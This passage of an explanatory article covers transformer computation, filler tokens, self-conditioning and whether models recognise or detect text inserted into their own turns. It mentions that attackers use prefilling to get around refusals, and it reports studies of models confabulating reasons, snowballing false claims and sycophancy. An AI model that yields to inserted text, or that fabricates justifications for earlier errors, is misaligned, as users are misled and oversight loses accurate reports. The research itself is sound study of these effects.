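| Proportional to $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | Finding out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

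A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups fit this description, with one state for each of the 120 orders.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each generated token records one step of the machine. To continue, the network must determine which symbol is now under the head. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the network adds up all the recorded movements to find the head's position. Attention can then retrieve the symbol most recently written there. The same few layers suffice for every step because the tokens store all the information needed to continue.

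The claims about what a transformer cannot do rest on widely believed but unproven conjectures that certain classes of problems are different. The claims about what it can do assume small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, in which each token either gets no weight or shares the weight equally with others. They also require numerical precision to grow slowly with the length of the text. The proofs show that suitable model weights exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large network for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

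Li and colleagues assume fixed precision instead, which is closer to how computers run these networks. A single pass is then even weaker and can solve only problems in $AC^0$, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. With $T$ written tokens, however, a transformer of constant depth can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can compute. The model can write the output of one gate per token and use earlier outputs to compute later ones. The vectors inside the network have to get slightly longer as the text grows.

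Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four kinds of problem. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, but theorists believe the other three (combining permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits) require many steps in sequence. On those three, transformers that didn't write out steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while those that did succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

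In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) asked whether an existing model could serve as a general-purpose computer. They used a Lag system, a simple machine whose memory is a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a table of rules, and deletes the first symbol. Some rules only copy a symbol from the front to the end, so the machine can cycle through its whole memory. A Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

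The researchers then wrote a system prompt that led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with greedy choice, to apply all 2,027 rules correctly. Every step of every program uses one of these rules, so testing each rule once covers runs of any length if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

In this proof, unlike in a chatbot, the string can grow without limit, the model reads only a small window near its front, and new symbols go to the far end instead of directly after the text just read. An ordinary loop with a fixed window cannot run every program because it has a finite number of states, even if that number is as large as Nardo's estimate for GPT-3. A table of 2,027 entries could also replace the model in the proof. Universality comes from combining simple rules with unlimited memory, and it is little evidence of how capable a model is in practice.

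### Dots instead of reasoning

A chain of thought adds both more passes and useful text for those passes to take as input. Pfau and colleagues separated these by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots. The dots are meaningless to a reader, but each one gives the network another position at which every layer runs.

The main test was a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every column, ignoring tens. For example, 05, 75 and 30 qualify, because the first digits add up to 10 and so do the second digits. A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples. Attention is good at comparing pairs, but finding triples is harder. With dots available, the network can add one pair of strings at each dot and then check whether a third string brings the total to zero. These checks don't depend on one another, so they can all run in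 parallel.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 strings, it scored 100 per cent with dots and 66 per cent, close to guessing, when it had to answer at once. The version without dots trained for five times as many rounds, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain its lower score. When the researchers let the last layer use only 60 per cent of the dots, the network still scored 98 per cent. There were about twice as many dots as pairs, so this result roughly fits a method that needs each pair only once.

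Dots cannot replace every kind of reasoning, because they make the computation wider but not deeper. A transformer with a polynomial number of dots is still within $TC^0$. This is true even if the model generates the dots itself, since each sampled dot is the same regardless of what the network has computed. In the cup problem, a dot after each swap would allow more parallel computation but would not record the order.

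The network also had difficulty learning to use the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, it stayed at about 71 per cent. It succeeded when half of its training examples showed the pairwise sums written out. Written examples in which each step depended on the one before did not help, presumably because the network cannot use dots to carry out such steps.

### Measurements without written reasoning

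Commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler when Pfau and colleagues wrote, but some newer models do. Around the end of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had recent models answer mathematics problems with no written reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of a set of relatively easy competition problems without filler, and 51 per cent with filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

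Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, provide evidence against the idea that filler helps only by changing how the model interprets the prompt, without any extra computation. They tested two large models with public weights on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
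| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Small system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Small system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Filler placed before the question did not help. This would be expected if the network uses filler positions for useful computation, because it cannot process a question at positions that come before it.

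The researchers also looked inside the networks and found that, in sums of two facts, the first fact appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the total was missing. In another test, they took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the keys and values at the dots from the first question into the second. The dots were identical in both, so only the hidden results changed. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th place among the candidates for the second, and in 13 per cent of cases it became the model's output.

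These questions need only a few steps, which fit within a large network's layers. The gap is larger for harder mathematics. In one experiment, He and colleagues let four open reasoning models finish their chains of thought, then replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 per cent. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 percentage points.

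Changing the order of the sentences in a chain of thought made almost no difference, but scrambling its individual tokens hurt performance as much as removing the chain. By the end of a chain, one of the sentences usually contains the answer, and the last pass only has to find it. Results from shortened chains support this. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33 per cent of the AIME problems, and that half already stated the right answer in 38 per cent of cases.

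Such losses show that the models relied on their written reasoning, but they don't show that the problems were too deep for one pass. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models the rearrangement problem in words. Without reasoning, none scored above 3 per cent, even with only four rearrangements, although a two-layer network trained for the task can follow about eight. The models did just as badly on a version that one pass could in principle solve by counting. Apparently they had never learned to solve in one pass the problems they could solve by writing out their reasoning.

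### What the loop does not add

The loop adds no new facts, because a chain of thought can use only the weights, the context and the random draws unless a tool brings in new text. If the weights and context contain no clue to someone's date of birth, more passes will not reveal it. For some tasks, extra passes use more compute without improving the answer. Jev, a model mentioned by He and colleagues, always answers in one pass and is intended for jobs such as classifying and routing requests.

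Some inferences with several steps do not require the loop. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Asked for the capital of the state in which Dallas is located, the model activated a representation of Dallas being in Texas and linked it to Austin being the capital of Texas, without writing the intermediate step, The Decoder reports.

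The study also found planning in rhymed verse. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the network already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", which later ended the second line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found similar behaviour in many models with a simpler method. They could change which rhyme a network produced by altering its internal activity.

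This kind of planning is compatible with training on next-token prediction, because a network can predict the opening words of a line more easily if it represents how the line might end. The network forms the same plan every time it reads the same first line, so the plan is not the secret choice that was missing in twenty questions. Sampling can still change the plan. If a random draw puts an unexpected word in the middle of the second line, "rabbit" may no longer fit, and the following passes will favour a different ending.

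## Does a model treat its own words as evidence?

Pre-training teaches a network to predict text that people wrote. Early words help to predict later ones partly because the same person wrote both. A spelling mistake in the first line of an email doesn't cause one in the second, but it suggests that the writer spells badly or was in a hurry, so another mistake is more likely. Pre-training rewards a network for using clues like this.

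In the sampling loop, the first spelling mistake may come from a chance draw rather than a bad speller. The next forward pass receives the same tokens either way, so it makes the same inference about the writer. This is one form of self-conditioning, the effect of a model's earlier output on what it produces next.

### A careful writer and a careless one

Suppose a network has learned from two kinds of writer who set out calculations line by line. Careful writers produced 90 per cent of the texts and get 1 per cent of their lines wrong. Careless writers produced the other 10 per cent and get 40 per cent wrong. (The figures are invented.) Before the first line, the chance of an error is

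$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.049.$$

Now suppose the loop happens to sample an error. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is careless becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.049} \approx 0.82,$$

and the chance that the next line is also wrong becomes

$$0.82 \times 0.4 + 0.18 \times 0.01 \approx 0.33.$$

One unlucky draw has made another error nearly seven times as likely, although the network's weights and the arithmetic encoded in them have not changed.

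| Lines in the context so far | Probability of a careless writer | Chance that the next line is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.9% |
| One error | 82% | 33% |
| Ten correct lines | 0.07% | 1.0% |
| Ten correct lines, then one error | 2.9% | 2.1% |

A correct line is much weaker evidence than an error, because careless writers get most lines right too. After an error on the first line, it takes eight correct lines in a row to bring the probability that the writer is careless back below 10 per cent. An error after ten correct lines raises that probability far less than an error at the start.

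A network can behave this way without containing anything like an explicit list of writers, as long as it predicts well. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about actions in general. A model trained on many agents correctly learns that what an agent does now is evidence of which agent it is, and therefore of what it will do later.

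None of this means that the loop makes more errors than the writers did. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the chance of an error on the second line, averaged over all rollouts, is still 4.9 per cent. The errors are bunched together, so that about one rollout in ten reads like the work of a careless writer and the rest read like the work of careful ones, which matches the training data. (Whether errors in real models spread further than this is a matter for measurement.)

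Other sampling settings break this match. If each line has one right and one wrong version, a temperature of 2 raises the chance of an error on the first line from 4.9 to about 18 per cent. The network has no information about the temperature, so it treats the extra errors as evidence of a careless writer. Greedy choice has the opposite effect, because it always selects the more probable version, which in this example is the right one. The text therefore contains no errors, and the network soon assigns almost no probability to a careless writer.

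### The prize and the frog

In the two-writer example, there is no actual writer, so nothing outside the text can show the inference to be wrong. When the hidden factor is a fact about the world, the inference can be checked against that fact. *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 DeepMind report by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, explains the difference with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records do not include what the expert was told.

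As a predictor, the model does well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once it has seen the expert open box A, it correctly predicts a prize:

$$P(\text{prize in A} \mid \text{chose A}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 1.$$

Then the model takes the expert's place. It still gives each box a probability of one half, so the loop picks one at random, say A. That choice joins the context, where it looks exactly like the expert's choice, and the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain after picking B. The correct probability is

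$$P(\text{prize in A} \mid \text{do(choose A)}) = 0.5.$$

The "do" comes from the mathematics of cause and effect and marks a value that somebody has set from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. In the records, the location of the prize determines which box the expert opens, so the choice is evidence of the location. A random draw provides no such evidence because the location doesn't affect it. Statisticians call a hidden factor like the location, which influences both a choice and its result, a confounder. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for the resulting mistake of treating a random draw as evidence.

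In general, let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards. Treating the action as evidence and treating it as an intervention give

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The second line leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an informed expert would have acted this way. A model that reasons correctly doesn't treat its own action as evidence, though it can still learn from what happens afterward.

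A second example in the report, with five slot machines, suggests that the results of a model's actions won't soon correct the delusion. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model that imitates this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is best falls from 20 to about 8 per cent. If it treats the choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33 per cent. The expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best one, whereas a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't, so every pull makes the model more confident in the machine it pulled, even when it loses.

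Ortega and colleagues print three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the model treated its choices as evidence, one run settled on the best machine, one settled on another machine, and one pulled machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds while winning only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly on the best machine. These runs are better as illustrations than as measurements, because even a model that was certain about machine 3 should pull something else 40 per cent of the time, which makes 19 pulls in 20 rounds very unlikely under the stated rules.

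Douglas and colleagues give an example from language in which a model is asked about a research paper, cannot identify its author, and guesses "Maxwell". In human writing, the name would be good evidence, because someone who names the author of a paper has usually seen the paper. On the next pass, the model's input includes its own guess, and it may go on to describe Maxwell's other work as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

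How much this matters depends on what else is in the context. If the context includes the paper's title page, the guess adds no information, and Ortega and colleagues expect the two ways of treating the model's words to give nearly the same predictions. They expect large differences when the context contains little information about the hidden fact and the model can't look it up.

A model should still infer some things about the author from its own words, because this helps it keep to one voice or character. If the network in the two-writer example treated every line as an intervention, the probability of a careless writer would stay at 10 per cent throughout. Each new line would come from a careful or a careless writer at random, whatever the style of the lines above it. Ideally, a sampled "Maxwell" would influence the later text's style and its consistency with the name, but not the model's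 confidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. Ordinary next-token training doesn't train a network to separate these effects, since they usually go together in human text.

### Training on the model's own choices

To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose changing what goes into the context during training. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts the expert's choice and then reads the expert's actual choice. Under their method, counterfactual teaching, the model predicts the expert's choice, then samples its own choice and reads that instead. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training program uses the answer only to compute the loss. The model also learns to predict what follows from its own choice. In the box example, a prize follows half the time, so the model learns to predict a prize with probability 0.5.

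The main drawback is that this needs an expert who has the hidden information and can respond to whatever the model does. Records of past experts are not enough, because if the recorded expert opened box B and the model picks A, the record doesn't show what the model would have found. The training program could switch to a record in which the expert opened A, but the prize was in A in that record, so training on it would teach the same delusion. Adding more records doesn't fix this. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from records alone as an open problem, and pre-training text consists of such records.

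In a conversation, a model should treat the user's words as evidence, but not its own. It therefore has to learn two versions of every token, one for each speaker. For a history of three symbols with two possible values each, this raises the number of cases from 8 to 64.

Douglas and colleagues tested a less demanding remedy, training a model again on its own attempts and their results. They used a small transformer and a game where a player sets 15 switches to open a padlock. The first ten positions of the code are always the same, and the last five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so the padlock opens as soon as they have set the last switches. The model learned to expect the padlock to open at that point even when it had guessed the positions itself.

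The researchers then trained the model on its own games, with failed attempts marked as failures. Its predictions moved closer to the actual results, and a measure of the gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16 to 17 per cent, because retraining couldn't supply the missing part of the code.

A model can also draw the wrong conclusion about who is acting. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round gives an even chance of winning, whatever comes next, and everything else loses. Suppose a network learns from players who choose at random and is then prompted to play as a winner. It will open with a heart two times out of three, because two thirds of the winners in the data did. Opening with a diamond would be better, since the network would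 then play diamonds to the end and win. But the data came from random players, most of whom choose a heart after opening with a diamond, and so lose.

Retraining on the network's own winning games also helps here. The share of diamond openings rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to the best possible play. They suggest that post-training improves assistants partly in this way, since it also uses text the model generated. This is plausible, but they tested it only on toy games.

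### Can a model recognise its own writing?

A model can discount its own words only if it can tell which words are its own. In a chat, marker tokens show where the assistant's turn begins. But a developer can often insert text after those tokens and let the loop continue from there, which is called prefilling. Researchers use prefilling in safety tests, and attackers use it to get around a model's refusals.

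Nothing in the context marks a token as sampled, so no network can distinguish a "bread" it sampled from a "bread" inserted at the same place in the same text. The network can only estimate whether a passage is the kind of text it would have produced. That estimate might rely on style, or on comparing each token with the network's predictions just before it. With either method, a token that the network sampled despite its low probability looks like an inserted one.

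The first experiments tested whether models could recognize their own style in separate passages, rather than in their own turns in a conversation. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models pairs of news summaries and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The much smaller Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of stronger models. After further training on examples drawn from 500 articles, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both scored above 90 per cent, so the summaries contained enough clues even where the models had not been using them. When GPT-4 saw only one summary at a time, it rarely identified any as its own, including those it had written.

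A model's ability to recognize its own text probably comes from post-training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the chat version of a small Llama model could reliably tell its own text from human text, but the base version could not. They think the chat model uses what it learned from its own output during post-training, which the base model did not go through. They also found a direction in the chat model's internal activity that tracked these judgements. By strengthening or weakening it, they could make the model say that it had or had not written a text, regardless of who wrote it.

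In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which of the ten had written a given passage. The models were right about 10 to 11 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. On passages of about 500 words, almost 98 per cent of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40 per cent of the passages. When asked only whether a passage was their own, the models averaged 72 per cent accuracy on the long passages, but answering "no" every time would have scored 90 per cent.

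The two results conflict less than they seem to, because choosing between two summaries requires only a comparison, while naming an author also requires correct information about which models exist and how they write. One GPT-5 response ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet. This mistake is stronger evidence about the age of the training data than about the model's ability to recognise style. Still, Bai and colleagues give good reason to doubt that models routinely recognise their own writing.

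### Inserted answers

A model may have better clues when the words appear in its own turn, because the network has already computed predictions for that place in the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use these clues. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically replied that it had been an accident.

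That reply alone proves little, since anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" didn't fit. So Lindsey repeated the test, adding a pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the network's internal state while it processed the sentence, before it reached the inserted answer. The visible text was the same, but the model tended to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding a pattern for an unrelated word, or adding the "bread" pattern after the answer, did not have the same effect. The models' responses must therefore have depended on something computed before the answer, as well as on the visible text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, but Lindsey describes the models' introspective abilities in general as highly unreliable.

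*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports the reverse manipulation. A model answered a vague request in its own words and correctly said that nobody had inserted the answer. The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a more specific request that called for a different answer. The model now said that its own answer had been inserted. This worked in all eight subject areas tested, though not at every point where the researchers tried the swap. The swap could work even after the answer was complete, which suggests that the network compares intention and text only when asked.

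Most attempts at replication concern a related experiment by Lindsey, in which the model must detect and name a concept that researchers have added to its internal state. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both often detected that something was unusual but could not reliably name the concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. At one of the settings that worked best, Qwen also claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, although it reported added thoughts more often than it made such false claims. It rarely said yes to plain questions whose answer is clearly no, so its bias towards saying yes seems specific to prompts worded like the one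 about added thoughts.

Other work raises similar doubts. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reproduced the 20 per cent rate in a small Llama model, but performance collapsed when the researchers changed the question's wording. *Introspection or entropy?* examined 14 open models and traced their shifts towards "yes" to how confident each model had been in its answer before the manipulation. These criticisms do not directly affect the inserted-answer test, where the added concept has to match the inserted word, but they are a reason for others to repeat that test on more models.

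Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models detect inserted text in a larger study, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, which did not manipulate the models' internals. They used harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent games or blockbusters. They inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or an earlier turn. Then they let the model continue and asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it flagged 95 per cent of the insertions into its reasoning.

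The model sometimes recognised an insertion and followed it anyway. When the researchers inserted the opening of an answer, Opus 4.5 said in 28 per cent of cases that the text was not its own but still supported the inserted preference. When they inserted an earlier turn, the more common pattern was to return to its usual preference without flagging anything. Models seem to use different clues to detect an insertion and to choose a final answer. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often, but their final answers did not change consistently. Whether the inserted text agreed with the model's usual preference had a large effect on the final answer and a smaller one on detection.

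Some of the clues had little to do with authorship. In records of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and detection rates changed when the researchers removed the tags.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations and asked the models to continue. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 occasionally wrote that they would not have said what was in the replacement text. The other models continued without comment.

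## Do a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes?

In the two-writer example, one unlucky draw made further errors more likely because the network treated it as evidence of a careless writer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they describe in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) They asked yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. More than 95 per cent of the replies began with "Yes" or "No", so the network had to choose an answer in a single forward pass. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and the product is 9685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677.

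The researchers used 1,500 questions about prime numbers, the universities that US senators attended, and connecting flights. They took the false claims from the wrong answers and asked the same model about them in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. In these cases the error came from the first word of the reply rather than from missing knowledge. That word had committed the text to a conclusion, and later passes supplied reasons that fitted it. The percentages may be too high, because the correct answer to these follow-up questions was always "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" would score well whatever the claim.

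Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. They got every senator question right, and error rates fell to 10 per cent or less for primes and 30 per cent or less for flights. But about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could separately recognise as false. In one chain of thought, ChatGPT stated that three flights left a city when there were only two, and then invented a third.

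*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, looks for the same pattern in long factual answers by checking each claim in turn. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the chance that a claim was unsupported was 74 per cent after a supported claim and about 80 per cent after an unsupported one. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 29 and about 50 per cent. The larger model made fewer unsupported claims, but its chance of making one rose more when the previous claim was also unsupported.

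The pattern held when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which helps rule out differences between easy and hard topics as the explanation. But an answer can also move from a well-known part of its topic to an obscure part, and that obscurity can cause several false claims in a row. To test whether errors themselves cause more errors, researchers have to insert errors into the context and leave the rest of the task unchanged.

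### A running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model looks up their values and adds them to a running total. If the user first names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57. If the user then names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39.

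A model can fail a long task because it lacks a fact, chooses the wrong steps, or slips while carrying out the right ones. In this task the dictionary supplies the facts and the user's words supply the plan, so the model can fail only by slipping. Sinha and colleagues wanted to isolate slips because other researchers had treated failures on long puzzles as evidence that models cannot reason.

Even rare slips matter in a long task. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes $H$ steps without error with probability $p^H$. The number of steps at which this falls to one half is

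$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

An accuracy of 99 per cent per step gives 69 steps, and 99.9 per cent gives 693.

The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the formula's assumption of a constant $p$. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error did not automatically cause this fall.

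The decline could be explained by either the growing length of the context or the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the number of turns fixed, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further.

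Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories containing errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is related to the way models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A model picks up patterns from wrong answers as well as correct ones, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

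The experiment is good evidence that wrong answers in the history cause further errors, but it doesn't establish how. The wrong answers might lead the network to predict a careless author's text, as in the two-writer example, or they might make the task less clear, because the answers no longer follow from the words and their values. Some of the counted errors could also be corrections, since a model that fixed an old error and gave the true total would apparently be marked wrong. This is unlikely to explain much here, because in a separate test, models answering without written reasoning couldn't add more than six values in one turn, so they could hardly have recalculated a total from a hundred.

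Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in records of failed attempts by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They judged that about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. Typically the agent repeated an action that had already failed. These are rough estimates from reading annotations, and nobody varied the histories to test whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

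### Reasoning before each answer

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation of the text. Or the models may benefit because software removes their reasoning from past turns, so they work through each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation. But a model that ignores its earlier answers presumably has to add up the words from all the turns again, so the thinking models may have avoided the problem by doing a different calculation.

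Step-by-step reasoning alone did not stop Gemma 3 models from becoming less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose, even when the researchers generated reasoning to go with the planted answers. Removing the old reasoning did not work either, because the models then saw only bare answers in their history, continued in that style, and stopped reasoning altogether. A model's past output can therefore lower its accuracy without containing any mistakes. These trials don't show which of the two explanations is right, because the Gemma models lacked both the Qwen3 thinking models' training and their ability to keep reasoning once old reasoning was removed.

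Shortening the history helped models that did not reason. When the software kept only the most recent turns, Gemma 3 12B kept the total correct for longer, and shorter windows worked better. This works because the task needs nothing older than the last total, but many real tasks need earlier information. A short window also removes the difficulty of handling a long context, so the gain can't all be attributed to hiding past errors.

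When told to check their previous total before each turn, the Gemma models did better at first, but the checks filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

Reasoning had a much larger effect on how many values a model could add within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the most values each model could add with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. One pass can in principle add a long list of numbers, so the limit of six for direct answers reflects what those networks had learned, not their depth. This test has no earlier turns, but a slip in the reasoning still becomes part of the context for everything after it. GPT-5 must have made very few slips or recovered from them.

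### An error that stays but does not spread

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) uses an even simpler task. A model receives the records of a ledger one at a time. For each record, it writes how many it has processed so far, repeats a code in capitals, adds two numbers and copies a random string. Its answers stay in the context. The main model was Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result.

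Serval then changed one of the model's answers, at about step 100, so that the count in the history was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, every message after the change came with a short reminder of the last correct count. The model returned to the true count within two steps each time, and usually within one.

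The planted error persisted, but there is no sign that it made the model worse at counting. The model correctly added 1 to the previous number each time, as the task requires, but it started from a false number. All those steps would count as correct under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used. The model evidently relied on the number in its history over any other information in the context about the true count.

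In another experiment, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record. The model's count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs, each 200 steps long. Adding an exact reminder before each record prevented every counting error, while adding neutral text of the same length left errors in 19 of 20 runs. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that Serval could analyse, eight returned to the true count for at least five steps, and four of those later lost it again. When the reminder failed, the model's next answer sometimes continued from its own wrong number.

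The reminders came from a program that always had the right count, and an application with such a program would hardly need the model to count. The results also come from one small, compressed model and an unusually simple quantity. They suggest that it helps to state important values explicitly and often, but Serval did not test how often is enough.

The ledger task also gives some evidence that performance can decline without earlier mistakes. The model had to flag any code that had already appeared, and its error rate for this rose from 0.19 per cent per step before step 200 to 1.1 per cent after it. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, though this left just five late errors on each machine. An increase is not surprising, because at later steps the model had to check for repeats among more codes, over longer distances.

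### Mistakes in conversation

Questions and answers in an ordinary conversation are less uniform than entries in a ledger. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, built conversations from existing test questions, ordered so that each resembled the one before. They recorded whether each reply contained a false answer, a refusal or sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user. If $+$ stands for a reply with the behaviour and $-$ for one without it, their measure of persistence is

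$$P(+\mid +) + P(-\mid -) = 1 + P(+\mid +) - P(+\mid -).$$

A value of 1 means the previous reply makes no difference. A value of 1.13 means the behaviour is 13 percentage points more likely after a reply that showed it than after one that did not.

These values are hard to interpret when neighbouring questions are alike. Two false answers in a row may only mean that both questions were hard, and two refusals may only mean that both requests were dangerous. A further test therefore compared replies to the same question after different preceding replies. The table gives the difference in percentage points. The right-hand column comes from adding up the probabilities that Simhi and colleagues report for this test.

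| Behaviour and test | Similar questions in a row, three open models | Same question, Llama 3.1 8B only |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 13 | 3 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 12 | 3 |
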